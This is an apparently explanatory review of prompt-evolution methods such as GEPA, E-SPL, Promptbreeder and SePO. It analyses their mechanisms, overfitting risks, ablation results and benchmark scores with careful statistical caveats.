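Much of this improvement comes from giving answers in a form the evaluator can read. With the new prompt, DeepSeek got 14 more of the 250 test problems right, and nine more of its answers had a readable box. The evidence of better mathematics is stronger for Qwen, whose score in intermediate algebra rose from 63.5% to 92.3%, although this was one of several subgroups that the study did not set out to test.

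### When the lessons don't generalise

A search that tests many prompts on the same questions and keeps the best will tend to overstate its gain. If none of k candidates is really better than the starting prompt, the winner will still appear to be better by roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation questions and σ is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two prompts' scores on a question. In DeepSeek's HotpotQA run, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's winner gained 1.3 points in validation and lost 0.8 on the test. On MATH-500, luck could explain about 3.4 points, the validation gain was 6.0, and 4.4 of it survived. (These figures use a composite score that also rewards correct formatting.) The formula treats the candidates as independent, which they aren't, so it is only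 a rough guide.

A noisy evaluator makes this worse. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose its winning prompt on 24 tasks scored by a model whose judgements vary from run to run, and acknowledges that this inflates the winning prompt's score.

A model that reflects on a handful of failures can draw a plausible but wrong lesson from them. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, a reflective method that edits a document of advice. On HotpotQA, its one accepted edit for DeepSeek was an instruction to include the qualifiers attached to an answer. The evaluator favoured short answers, and the test score fell by 6.2 points. For Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the selection questions but lost 3.2 on the test. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had only 30 training examples, and its prompt scored 34.0% on new problems, compared with 62.4% for the prompt it started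 from. The paper attributes this to similar failures clustering together and pushing the prompt towards a narrow strategy. Lessons can also interfere with each other. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), Darshan and Divekar optimised prompts for model judges on several criteria at once and got no improvement in 6 of 10 configurations.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) describes overfitting in an agent that carries out tasks in a computer terminal. GEPA expanded the agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons named after individual tasks, and the pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that added new tasks, the agent passed 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the agent with the original prompt. After a second round of optimisation that included the new tasks, the prompt had 195 lines and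 the agent passed 72.7%. The percentages are consistent with 12 tasks and then 22, each tried twice, so the shortfall against the original prompt would be a single trial out of 44. The researchers also work for a company that was testing its own rival method. The task-specific lessons in the 103-line prompt are therefore better evidence of overfitting than the pass rates.

A prompt can also fit one model too closely. GEPA's developers found that evolved prompts transferred well between models. Prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, the model it evolved on, from 91.7% to 100% on algebra questions, but ordinary hand-written prompts beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results are compatible because the first compares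 an evolved prompt with a plain starting prompt, and the second compares one with a careful human prompt. On a new model, an evolved prompt could beat the plain prompt and still lose to the careful one. The scores in *Beyond the Answer* also appear to come from a test with 36 questions, where one answer is worth almost three points.

### Evolving prompts while training the weights

In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) present E-SPL, a method that evolves system prompts while reinforcement learning updates the model's weights. In each iteration, the model tries each of ten problems five times under each of three system prompts. The 150 attempts are used both to update the weights and to determine which prompts work.

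Prompt scores from different iterations are not comparable because each iteration has different problems and slightly different weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the ranking of the three prompts and treat it as the result of a small tournament. They use TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, to give each prompt an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. Beating a highly rated prompt raises μ more than beating a low-rated one, and σ shrinks with more rounds.

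The prompt with the highest μ + 2σ always enters the next iteration, and the other places go to recently created prompts chosen at random. A new child starts with its parent's μ and its parent's σ² plus 1. For example, a parent with μ = 30 and σ = 2 has a selection score of 34. Its child has σ = √5 ≈ 2.24 and a score of about 34.5, so it ranks ahead of the parent for selection.

Mutation starts from the best of the three prompts. A fixed copy of the model summarises each attempt and compares the successes and failures on the same problem. It skips problems that the model always or never solved, because they offer no contrast. For each remaining problem, it can propose up to two edits, each adding or changing one principle. It then combines the proposals from all the problems, merges overlapping principles, and applies the result to the prompt as a list of changes. This leaves the other principles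 unchanged, whereas GEPA has the model rewrite the whole prompt.

Crossover uses a table of each prompt's average return on each problem. With invented numbers and four problems, it could look like this:

| System prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

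P has the best average, but Q did best on problem 2 and R on problem 4. The model looks for principles in Q and R that could explain those wins and adds them to P. It also has to judge whether each win was just luck, which is possible with only five attempts per problem.

The success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt evolution only | 57.3 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
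| Weight training only (GRPO) | 56.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Both (E-SPL) | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 48.6 |

The first three columns are competition maths with DeepSeek-V3.1, and the last is question answering with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The combination beats either method alone in every column, but it makes three times as many attempts per problem as the GRPO runs. When Zhang and colleagues tripled GRPO's attempts, GRPO reached only 50.5% on HMMT and 39.2% on BeyondAIME, so the extra attempts don't explain the gain. Running evolution first and weight training afterwards got 58.1% on AIME, less than doing both at the same time.

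The BeyondAIME result is the best supported, because three repeated runs averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Most of the others come from single runs, and the 4.3-point lead over GRPO on AIME is about one problem in 30. Crossover made no clear difference. It raised the HMMT score from 51.6% to 52.7% but lowered the BeyondAIME score from 45.1% to 44.5%. For each benchmark, the table above gives the higher of the two scores.

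*P^2O* (2026), which also combines GEPA with weight training, reports larger gains over GRPO alone, of 21.5 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. The paper argues that leaked answers don't explain these gains, because typically fewer than 300 problems entered the feedback, too few for memorised answers to raise scores this much on new problems.

People can read and correct an evolved prompt, which they can't do with a weight update. Zhang and colleagues found principles in the prompts that were helpful but false as stated. The search agent also learned a risky rule. It marked a result as verified only if the exact phrase appeared on a reliable site, but it counted any address ending in ".org" as reliable. Since the agent's tool searched Wikipedia, training gave little reason to correct the ".org" rule.

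In E-SPL, a fixed model edits the prompts, and using the model being trained instead gave worse results. GEPA's reflection instruction is also fixed, so both systems use their failures to improve at the task, but the way they learn from those failures doesn't improve.

### What can weights learn that prompts can't?

In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a team that includes GEPA's lead developer writes that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Like E-SPL, their method alternates between the two. To measure what each contributed, they tested the original and trained weights with both the original and evolved prompts. On a hard version of HoVer, the evolved prompts alone scored 10.6%, the trained weights alone 11.6%, and both together 21.2%. On maths, nearly all of the gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights.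 However, these weights were trained alongside evolved prompts, so testing them without those prompts understates what ordinary weight training can do.

The same work shows how prompts can help train a model's weights. In a puzzle about finding a path between two labelled points, the model almost never succeeded at first, so nearly every group of attempts had equal rewards and reinforcement learning had almost no signal to learn from for about 250 steps. When GEPA was added, it used feedback on where each path went wrong to write prompts that helped the model solve a few puzzles, and the reward started to rise at around step 50.

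*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared weight training with a search over both prompts and the code that manages an agent's tools and context. For a model with 2 billion parameters answering search questions, this method matched the best weight-trained accuracy with far fewer rollouts. On maths, it achieved almost nothing until the model had first received a small amount of weight training.

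These experiments don't support a simple rule about which tasks suit prompts. GEPA beat GRPO by 14 to 19 points on the two retrieval tasks, but in E-SPL's search task weight training beat prompt evolution by 10 points. On maths, the weights mattered most for the small models tested by Tiwari and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, but prompts did about as well as weights for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. One possible explanation for the maths results is that a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, and a larger model has more of them.

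Two other results point to limits on what prompts can do. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for spotting false citations. The new prompt helped on unseen cases, but the small model still performed worse than leading models using the default prompt. In *FAPO* (2026), an automated optimiser found prompt edits insufficient on HoVer and changed the system itself to search four or five times instead of three. These changes raised scores by 25 to 49 points. No prompt wording could have retrieved the missing articles in that case, and more weight training might not have found them either.

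Prompt evolution and weight training also differ in when they use computing. GEPA's developers spent only $86 on runs for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, but the model has to process the evolved prompt every time it answers. For Qwen on MATH-500, Giummarra and colleagues found that the prompt and question grew from about 163 tokens to 1,414. The answers got shorter and came back faster, yet total tokens per response still rose by 63%. Weight training takes more computing at the start but doesn't lengthen the prompt, so counting only training rollouts favours prompt evolution more than counting all the computing over a system's lifetime would.

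## How does Promptbreeder evolve its own mutation instructions?

Promptbreeder (Google DeepMind, 2023) mutates and selects the instructions it uses to rewrite prompts, unlike GEPA and E-SPL. It also has several other new mechanisms, so a high score for the whole system doesn't show that evolving the instructions helped. Fernando and colleagues removed the mechanisms one at a time and found that most of the benefit came from how the search starts.

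### The unit of evolution

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. Each unit usually consists of two task prompts and one mutation prompt, and selection keeps or discards them together. In one of the paper's illustrations, a unit contains the task prompt "Draw a diagram representing the math problem" and the mutation prompt "Mutate the prompt with an unexpected twist".

Promptbreeder uses two task prompts because the model answers in two steps, as in Plan-and-Solve, an earlier hand-written method that has a model plan before it calculates. The model receives the question and the first task prompt and writes out its working. Promptbreeder then adds the second task prompt and a fixed ending for the model to complete, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

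In the few-shot version, the unit also holds two or three worked answers, which the model sees as examples before each question. The model wrote these answers to earlier questions, and Promptbreeder keeps only those that reached the right result.

The model rewrites a task prompt P using a mutation prompt M, so P′ = LLM(M + P). It rewrites M using a hyper-mutation prompt H, so M′ = LLM(H + M). H is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". If M is "Say that instruction again in another way", the model might return "Restate the instruction in fewer and clearer words" as M′.

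Promptbreeder scores only the task prompts. A mutation prompt spreads when the task prompts in its unit outscore their competitors. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene can spread because it sits near a useful one on the same chromosome.

### Starting prompts

The user supplies a short problem description, which for GSM8K was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". To write each starting task prompt, Promptbreeder draws one mutation prompt from a list of 56 and one "thinking style" from a list of 39, joins both to the description, and has the model continue the text. The mutation prompt then stays in the unit.

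The thinking styles are general advice about problems, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" The mutation prompts range from "How would you help an LLM to follow the instruction?" to "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" The two lists allow 56 × 39 = 2,184 pairs, which lead to very different prompts. The prompts for GSM8K included "Draw a diagram representing the problem" and "Do NOT use words to write your answer".

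People wrote both lists, and Fernando and colleagues advise users to add what they know about their own field. They also show that a model can write such a list from the problem description alone. The model lists ten helpful ideas, elaborates on each, and repeats this for three levels.

### Selection and diversity

Promptbreeder selects units by binary tournament, as in the round done by hand. In each generation, it pairs the 50 units at random and scores each unit on 100 random questions from the training set. A run usually lasts 20 to 30 generations.

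The fresh questions make the scores noisy, but a unit that wins by luck has to win again on different questions in the next generation. Fernando and colleagues decided against a fixed set of questions, which would have given steadier scores, because the prompts might then generalise less well. A run of 20 generations took about 12 hours and 301 million input tokens, roughly 60 times the token budget that Zehle and colleagues later gave each method in their comparison.

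Populations like this tend to fill up with near-copies of one successful prompt. Promptbreeder has three countermeasures for a search that gets stuck:

- It puts a string of random characters, typically 50 of them, in front of the text that the model is about to rewrite.
- It uses fitness sharing, which lowers the score of a prompt that has many close relatives in the population.
- It varies the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. Each unit starts with a temperature between 1 and 2, and every copy changes it by up to 0.2 in either direction.

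The temperature is therefore a second part of the search rule that evolves, though it is a number and not an instruction.

### How a winner's copy changes

Whenever a winner reproduces, Promptbreeder picks one mutation operator at random, with equal probability. Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes but describe ten procedures, because crossover and the shuffling of worked answers also run with their own probabilities. The examples below use the four arithmetic prompts from earlier, which scored 8 (A), 7 (B), 6 (C) and 5 (D) out of 10. The new prompts are invented unless otherwise noted.

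**Direct mutation** takes two forms. Zero-order prompt generation creates a new task prompt without using the winner's text. The model receives the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:", and its first hint, perhaps "Find out what the question is asking for", becomes the new task prompt. This can bring a population back to the original problem if it has drifted away. First-order prompt generation is the ordinary mutation P′ = LLM(M + P). If M is "In one short sentence, here is how I would best follow this instruction", prompt B might become "I would do one step at a time and write down each result."

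**Estimation of distribution** operators generate a new prompt from patterns in many existing ones. In the plain version, the model receives a numbered list of the population's task prompts in random order and continues it. After three prompts, it might add "4. Work line by line and check the last number." To keep the list varied, Promptbreeder leaves out any prompt that means almost the same thing as another entry, as measured by BERT, an older language model.

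The list omits scores because, in early trials that included them, the model didn't seem to interpret them correctly and copied existing entries. Yang and colleagues, however, found that OPRO did worse without scores. The two teams used different prompts and probably different versions of Google's models, so both findings may be right.

The ranked version sorts the list from worst to best, so D is number 1 and A is number 4. But in the heading, Fernando and colleagues tell the model that the order is descending. They also tell it that number 5, which it is about to write, is the best response and resembles number 4 more than number 1. These statements contradict each other, since number 5 would be the worst in a descending list. They write that they "lied" to the model because it otherwise stuck too closely to the last entry.

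Fernando and colleagues chose this wording after an experiment with made-up prompts and scores. For each way of describing the population, they sampled 100 new prompts, reversed the ranking, and checked whether the new prompts changed. When the list showed numerical scores, reversing them made no difference. A correctly described ranking did affect the new prompts, but they clustered around the bottom of the list. Combining the ranking with the contradictory description gave more varied prompts. They expect other models to behave differently and recommend repeating the test for each one.

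The third operator in this class uses a unit's ancestry. Promptbreeder stores every prompt in that lineage that was once the best in the population and lists them from oldest to newest under the heading "GENOTYPES FOUND IN ASCENDING ORDER OF QUALITY". If the list runs from "Answer the question" to B to A, the model might continue with "Write each step on its own line, and check each one before the next."

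Promptbreeder changes its mutation prompts through hyper-mutation, which has two versions. The zero-order version writes a new mutation prompt from the problem description and a random thinking style. A style about simplifying might lead to "Rewrite the instruction so that it asks for one small sum at a time." The first-order version uses a hyper-mutation prompt, H, to rewrite the unit's existing mutation prompt, M, giving M′ = LLM(H + M). In both cases, Promptbreeder immediately applies the new mutation prompt to the unit's task prompt, so the next tournament tests its effect.

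Only first-order hypermutation creates a new mutation prompt by revising an existing one. Zero-order hypermutation starts from scratch each time, and it was the more successful of the two in one GSM8K run.

In **Lamarckian mutation**, Promptbreeder gives the model worked answers that reached the right result, presents them as the work of a friend who followed an instruction, and has the model guess the instruction. In the paper's example, one answer correctly counts the possible passwords with two letters and three digits, and includes a checklist about reading carefully and double-checking. From this the model inferred a prompt that begins "Break down the question and solve step-by-step" and repeats the checklist.

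Unlike GEPA, which learns mainly from failures, this operator learns only from successes, and it counts a worked answer as a success if the final answer is correct. In the same example, a second worked answer sets 89 − 9a equal to 9a − 89 and wrongly concludes that a is 10. The operator still included it in the material for the new prompt because it ended in the right letter.

**Crossover and context shuffling.** After any other mutation, Promptbreeder has a 10% chance of replacing a task prompt with one from another unit, favouring units with high scores. It copies the prompt word for word, unlike EvoPrompt, where the model blends the parents. Mutation prompts never cross over. Context shuffling changes the worked answers in the few-shot version. When the list is full, a new correct answer replaces a random old one, and sometimes Promptbreeder redraws the whole list.

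### How strongly does selection act on mutation prompts?

The operators have a consequence that Fernando and colleagues don't discuss. Only two of them use the mutation prompt that a unit already has, namely first-order prompt generation and the ranked list, which includes it in the heading. The two hyper-mutations replace it. With equal chances for every operator, use and replacement are equally likely, so a mutation prompt helps to write on average

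(2/n) / (2/n) = 1

further task prompt along any one line of descent before a hyper-mutation replaces it. The number of operators, n, cancels out. Together with its use at birth, that makes two trials, each judged by a score on 100 questions that also depends on the parent prompt and on luck. A mutation prompt can have more trials in total if its unit leaves many copies. Even so, this is little evidence for telling a good rewriting instruction from a mediocre one.

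### The results of 2023

Fernando and colleagues tested Promptbreeder with PaLM 2-L on eight collections of questions. For the 2024 version of the paper, they added a valuable control, which generates 2,000 starting prompts in the usual way and never evolves them. These are the scores without worked examples, in percent:

| Task | Plan-and-Solve+ | 2,000 starting prompts, no evolution | Promptbreeder |
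|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 92.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 74.4 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 86.3 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic in several steps) | 60.5 | 65.5 | 83.9 |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 39.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 73.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
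| Average | 71.4 | 80.5 | 84.7 |

Promptbreeder beat Plan-and-Solve+, an improved version of Plan-and-Solve, by 13 points on average. Its prompts accounted for 9 of those points before any evolution. Evolution added 18.4 points on GSM8K but only 2.2 on average over the other seven tasks. Fernando and colleagues point out that when accuracy is near 100%, a small gain can remove many of the remaining errors, as on MultiArith, where the error rate halved. But that test had about 300 questions, so halving the error rate meant roughly one more correct answer.

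Promptbreeder also scored higher on GSM8K than OPRO, with 83.9% against the 80.2% that Yang and colleagues had published. The 3.7-point lead is hard to interpret because the two teams ran their tests differently. Both used PaLM 2-L, but APE's prompt "Let's work this out in a step by step way" scored 77.9% in the Promptbreeder experiments and about 59% in the OPRO experiments.

The winning GSM8K prompt was the single word "SOLUTION", followed by a stray quotation mark. This version of PaLM 2-L had no training in following instructions and only continued text. The word "solution" often comes just before worked steps in textbooks and on websites, so the prompt probably made the model more likely to continue with such steps. An instruction to think carefully doesn't have this advantage with this kind of model.

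Promptbreeder may also have chosen this prompt partly by luck, because it returns the unit with the highest of one or two thousand noisy training scores. Another prompt in the population may have been better. This doesn't inflate the test result of 83.9%, which comes from separate questions.

Promptbreeder evolved much longer prompts for hate-speech classification. On ETHOS, a collection of online comments, the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech" scored 80%. Promptbreeder reached 89% with a pair of paragraph-length prompts that define hate speech, list criteria such as the target group and the context, and warn that satire may not count. These prompts are a more useful result than "SOLUTION" because a person can read the criteria and disagree with them.

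The few-shot version of Promptbreeder matched or beat APE on 21 of the 24 short language tasks that Zhou and colleagues had used. However, APE's results came from a different model, and Promptbreeder's average score was only slightly higher, at 82% compared with 81%. Promptbreeder scored only 7% at rewriting sentences in a formal style and 0% at finding what several things have in common.

Promptbreeder also worked with GPT-3.5. Two versions of that model each scored about 53% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step", and 65.5% and 63.9% with evolved prompts. One of the evolved prompts included an instruction to give the final answer "in Arabic numeral format as 71" and advice to take breaks. That advice probably comes from one of the 56 original mutation prompts, which includes a suggestion to take a short rest from the problem.

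### How much did self-reference contribute?

To test each part of the system, Fernando and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time and ran it with a smaller population of 10 for 20 generations (200 evaluations). When they removed hyper-mutation or the Lamarckian operator, ordinary prompt mutation took its place. When they removed the rewriting of the starting prompts, every unit began with the bare problem description. In the last test, every unit began with the same mutation prompt instead of a random one from the list.

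The table gives the change in the population's average score over the whole run, in points. A negative number means the mechanism had been helping.

| Task | No hyper-mutation | No Lamarckian operator | No rewriting of starting prompts | No random choice of first mutation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | −0.1 | −0.3 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | −0.8 | −3.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −1.7 | −2.3 | −13.7 | −2.4 |
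| GSM8K | −4.1 | −4.7 | −13.0 | +4.8 |
| MultiArith | −4.4 | −8.1 | −9.9 | +2.1 |
| SingleEq | +1.8 | −1.2 | −5.5 | 0.0 |
| StrategyQA | −16.4 | −7.1 | −11.2 | −12.1 |
| SVAMP | −1.1 | −2.0 | −7.3 | −2.5 |
| Average | −3.3 | −3.6 | −8.7 | −1.5 |

Rewriting the starting prompts helped most, adding 8.7 points on average. Fernando and colleagues count this step as self-referential because the model rewrites text that will later steer it. But the step happens only once, before the first tournament, and uses instructions that people wrote, so it isn't a loop.

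Removing hyper-mutation, the mechanism that distinguishes Promptbreeder, lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. More than half of that effect comes from StrategyQA, and the average drop is only 1.5 points when StrategyQA is excluded. The figures have no error bars, so an effect of this size could be due to chance. The test also removed both hyper-mutation operators together, so it is unclear which of them helped. A steady supply of new mutation prompts could produce the same benefit even if later mutation prompts inherited nothing from improved ones.

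The design also put hyper-mutation at a disadvantage. Scores were averaged over the whole run, which favors better starting prompts because they raise the score in every generation. A better mutation prompt has to appear, spread and then produce better task prompts, and ten units over 20 generations leave little time for that. These experiments are therefore equally weak evidence that evolving mutation prompts helps and that it couldn't help in a longer search.

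The 2,000-prompt control doesn't show whether evolving the mutation prompt helps. Its 18-point deficit on GSM8K shows that evolution as a whole helped there, but evolution includes all the other operators. Another control gave Promptbreeder APE's method for creating initial prompts and its fixed mutation prompt. It averaged only 45% on the 24 language tasks, compared with 82% for the few-shot version. The gap is weaker evidence for evolving the mutation prompt than its size suggests, because the control also changed the initial prompts, and APE's mutation prompt allows only paraphrases.

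### When the task description is missing

The Lamarckian operator mattered most when the user's description gave no information about the task. In the 2023 version of the paper, Fernando and colleagues repeated the hate-speech test with the description "Solve the Problem". The full system still reached 81.6%, slightly more than the hand-written prompt that names the task, but only 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator. Since the answers are yes or no, even a poor prompt gets some right, and the model can work out the task from those correct answers.

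Promptbreeder also reports a test that removed hyper-mutation and both kinds of random starting text at once, which gave 68.7%. Restoring what appears to be hyper-mutation raised this to 70.4%, and restoring the random mutation prompts raised it to 73.7%. The remaining 7.9 points, up to 81.6%, would then come from rewriting the starting prompts. Each gain depends on the order in which the parts are restored, but rewriting the starting prompts again adds much more than hyper-mutation.

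A bad task description did more lasting damage on GSM8K. When Fernando and colleagues used "Write some text" as the description, the best prompts' accuracy rose from 57.5% to 66.6% over 2,500 evaluations. With "Write a poem", it rose from 33.8% to 57.7%. Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with an accurate one-sentence description, so the description a person wrote mattered more here than most of Promptbreeder's other components.

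### The best mutation prompts

For one GSM8K run, Fernando and colleagues list the mutation prompts that most often turned a task prompt into a better one. Comparing them with the texts that people had written for the system is instructive:

| Mutation prompt | How often it produced a better task prompt | Closest hand-written text |
|---|---|---|
| "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" | 24.1% | The hyper-mutation prompt H, with one letter changed |
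| "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences", with a request to keep it simple | 17.8% | None |
| "As a really good teacher, explain the instruction", as if to a child | 16.2% | One of the 56 original mutation prompts, with one word changed |
| "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child" | 10.0% | Partly the same original prompt |
| "100 hints" | 4.3% | The "list of 100 hints" operator |
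| "A list of 100 hints" | 3.4% | The same operator |

The most successful "evolved" mutation prompt is almost exactly the sentence that Fernando and colleagues had written to improve mutation prompts. When the model was given that sentence and a mutation prompt, it most likely repeated the sentence instead of following it. The copy then entered the population as a mutation prompt and did well.

Four of the six entries are close to hand-written text. Only the request for separate sentences looks like a substantial invention, and it was less successful than H. Selection may still have helped by favouring good instructions over silly ones, but that is closer to choosing among existing instructions than to learning to write better ones.

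The ablations fit this reading. On GSM8K, the population scored 4.8 points higher when every unit started with the same mutation prompt instead of one drawn at random from the list of 56. That shared prompt was also "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

### Later tests of the same idea

Reported benefits from evolving the optimiser itself are larger in newer systems. *One Prompt Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a method for extracting information to suit different users. Removing the outer loop that evolves the optimiser lowered the main score from 74.6 to 57.6, the largest drop from removing any component. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) evolves an agent's written skills quickly and the instructions for improving them more slowly. Freezing those instructions lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 48.9% on one question-answering test, from 45.3% to 37.2% on another, and from 94.2%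 to 92.3% in a simulated household.

These drops suggest that evolving the improver can help more than it did in Promptbreeder, but they need careful interpretation. On the first question-answering test in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, removing any other component lowered the score more than freezing the slow part did. The household scores are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, in which case the difference would be a single task.

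Comparisons that use Promptbreeder as a baseline don't necessarily test self-reference either. The version in *Embedding by Elicitation* picks at random from three fixed mutation instructions, which ask for a clearer prompt, more explicit reasoning or fewer words.

### What stays fixed

When Fernando and colleagues ran a model in a self-referential loop, feeding its output back to it with no other text, it sometimes derailed into irrelevant material and sometimes got stuck repeating itself. A higher temperature helped it stop repeating. Promptbreeder reduces both risks by regularly adding text from outside the loop, such as the problem description and the thinking styles.

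Promptbreeder keeps the structure of prompting fixed. A unit with two task prompts applies both, in the same order, to every question. The search can change the prompts' wording, but it can't add a third step, skip a step for easy questions or send different questions to different prompts. Fernando and colleagues contrast this with human thought, which can reorganise its own procedure as it goes.

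The evaluator is also fixed, so Promptbreeder can develop new ways to generate prompts but not new ways to evaluate them.

The hyper-mutation prompt is fixed too, and *SePO* criticises Promptbreeder for this hand-written top level. Adding another level to evolve the hyper-mutation prompt in the same way would not solve this, because somebody would have to write the instruction for rewriting it.

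## Can a prompt optimiser improve itself?

*SePO* avoids Promptbreeder's hand-written top level. Its prompt agent is a language model whose system prompt explains how to improve other agents' system prompts, and it follows the same instructions to rewrite its own system prompt. In Promptbreeder's notation, M and H are the same text, so nobody has to write another instruction above them.

Experiments give some support to the claim that a loop like this makes the optimiser better at improving prompts. They give less support to the claim that the improvement carries over to tasks outside the optimiser's training. They don't yet establish that each improvement makes the next one larger, which is what people often mean by recursive self-improvement.

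### How SePO works

The prompt agent receives a description of a task, the current system prompt of the agent that performs it, and 16 of that agent's answers, about half of them wrong. It works out what the prompt does well and badly, then writes a new version. Up to this point, it is a reflective optimiser like GEPA. Tao, Wu and Wong, who developed SePO, added the self-reference by splitting the work into two stages:

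1. In pre-training, the search evolves the prompt agent's own system prompt on a pool of tasks. The parent prompt supplies the instructions that the agent follows and is also the text that it rewrites. A version scores well if the prompts it writes raise other agents' accuracy.
2. In fine-tuning, the prompt agent keeps the best version from pre-training and uses it to evolve a system prompt for one target task.

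Despite their names, neither stage changes any weights. One question in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that such a system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. In SePO, this happens only during pre-training, because the optimiser stays the same throughout fine-tuning.

Both stages run the same search. It begins with one hand-written prompt in an archive and lasts five generations. In each generation, SePO draws two parents from the archive and the prompt agent writes one child from each. A prompt a has a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to

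wₐ = exp((sₐ − s_max) / τ) / (1 + cₐ)^0.4,

where sₐ is its score, s_max is the best score in the archive, and cₐ is the number of children it already has. τ is two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst scores, or 0.05 if that is larger.

Suppose three prompts score 0.70, 0.64 and 0.58, and the best one already has two children. The best and worst scores differ by 0.12, so τ is 0.08, and the three weights are 0.64, 0.47 and 0.22. The best prompt has a 48% chance of selection, the middle one 35% and the worst 17%. Without the penalty for having children, the best prompt's chance would be 59%. This τ also keeps the worst prompt's exponential factor from falling below e^−1.5, or 22% of the best prompt's, so even a poor prompt can be the starting point for a later improvement.

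A child prompt joins the archive if it scores at least as well as its parent on the same examples, with no allowance for noise. If parent and child each had an independent 50% chance of getting each example right, the child would pass a 16-example test about 57% of the time. The archive therefore probably contains some prompts that are no better than their parents.

The weights of both models stay fixed, and so do the scoring, the formula for choosing parents, the admission rule and the template that presents the results. The prompt agent can change its advice on rewriting, but it can't increase the number of test questions per child or the number of generations.

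The hand-written starting prompt is a short workflow of analysis, proposal and final selection. The evolved version that Tao, Wu and Wong publish keeps this workflow and adds five principles. One forbids telling a task agent to be brief or to skip steps. Another is to make targeted additions instead of sweeping changes, so that the new prompt doesn't break what already works. Most of the principles warn against edits that can do harm, which fits an admission rule that rejects any child scoring below its parent.

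### Does the optimiser get better?

Tao, Wu and Wong used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prompt agent and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the task agent, and averaged the results over five runs. The scores, in percent, were:

| Version | AIME 2025 (maths) | ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | GPQA (science) | MBPP (short programs) | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written task prompt | 57.55 | 37.30 | 76.46 | 91.20 | 96.95 | 71.89 |
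| SePO | 64.22 | 43.39 | 78.18 | 96.20 | 99.90 | 76.38 |
| SePO without self-improvement | 62.81 | 39.76 | 76.21 | 95.95 | 99.95 | 74.94 |
| SePO without the archive | 57.24 | 41.58 | 73.74 | 91.10 | 99.55 | 72.64 |

The version without self-improvement skips pre-training and uses the hand-written prompt agent for fine-tuning. It gains 3.05 points over the hand-written task prompts, and self-improvement adds another 1.44, about a third of the total gain of 4.49. Half of those 1.44 points come from ARC-AGI-1, whose training puzzles were in the pre-training pool. The paper doesn't report the spread across the five runs, so it is hard to say how much of the gain from self-improvement could be due to chance.

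Replacing the archive with a search that always continues from the latest candidate lowered performance by 3.74 points, more than twice as much. The resulting prompts did worse than hand-written ones on three of the five tasks. The largest single contribution thus seems to come from the archive, which people designed and SePO can't change.

The 1.44-point gain also required pre-training, which tested ten more candidates and cost $37.14, a cost Tao, Wu and Wong spread over the five target tasks. They didn't test whether the hand-written prompt agent would have caught up if they had spent the same money on a longer fine-tuning search for it. They also didn't test using the hand-written prompt for all the rewriting during pre-training. Without this second comparison, the gain could come from ordinary optimisation of the prompt agent's instructions, with the self-reference adding nothing. The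 five generations also allow a chain of at most five self-rewrites.

TextGrad, a rival method that passes written criticism back through a system, averaged only 70.39%. Tao, Wu and Wong suggest that its fixed optimiser held it back, but their own ablation counts against this, because SePO averaged 74.94% with a fixed optimiser. When they pre-trained a separate prompt agent on each target task alone, the average was 74.09%, slightly lower than with no pre-training. Any benefit from self-improvement therefore came from practising on a mixture of tasks.

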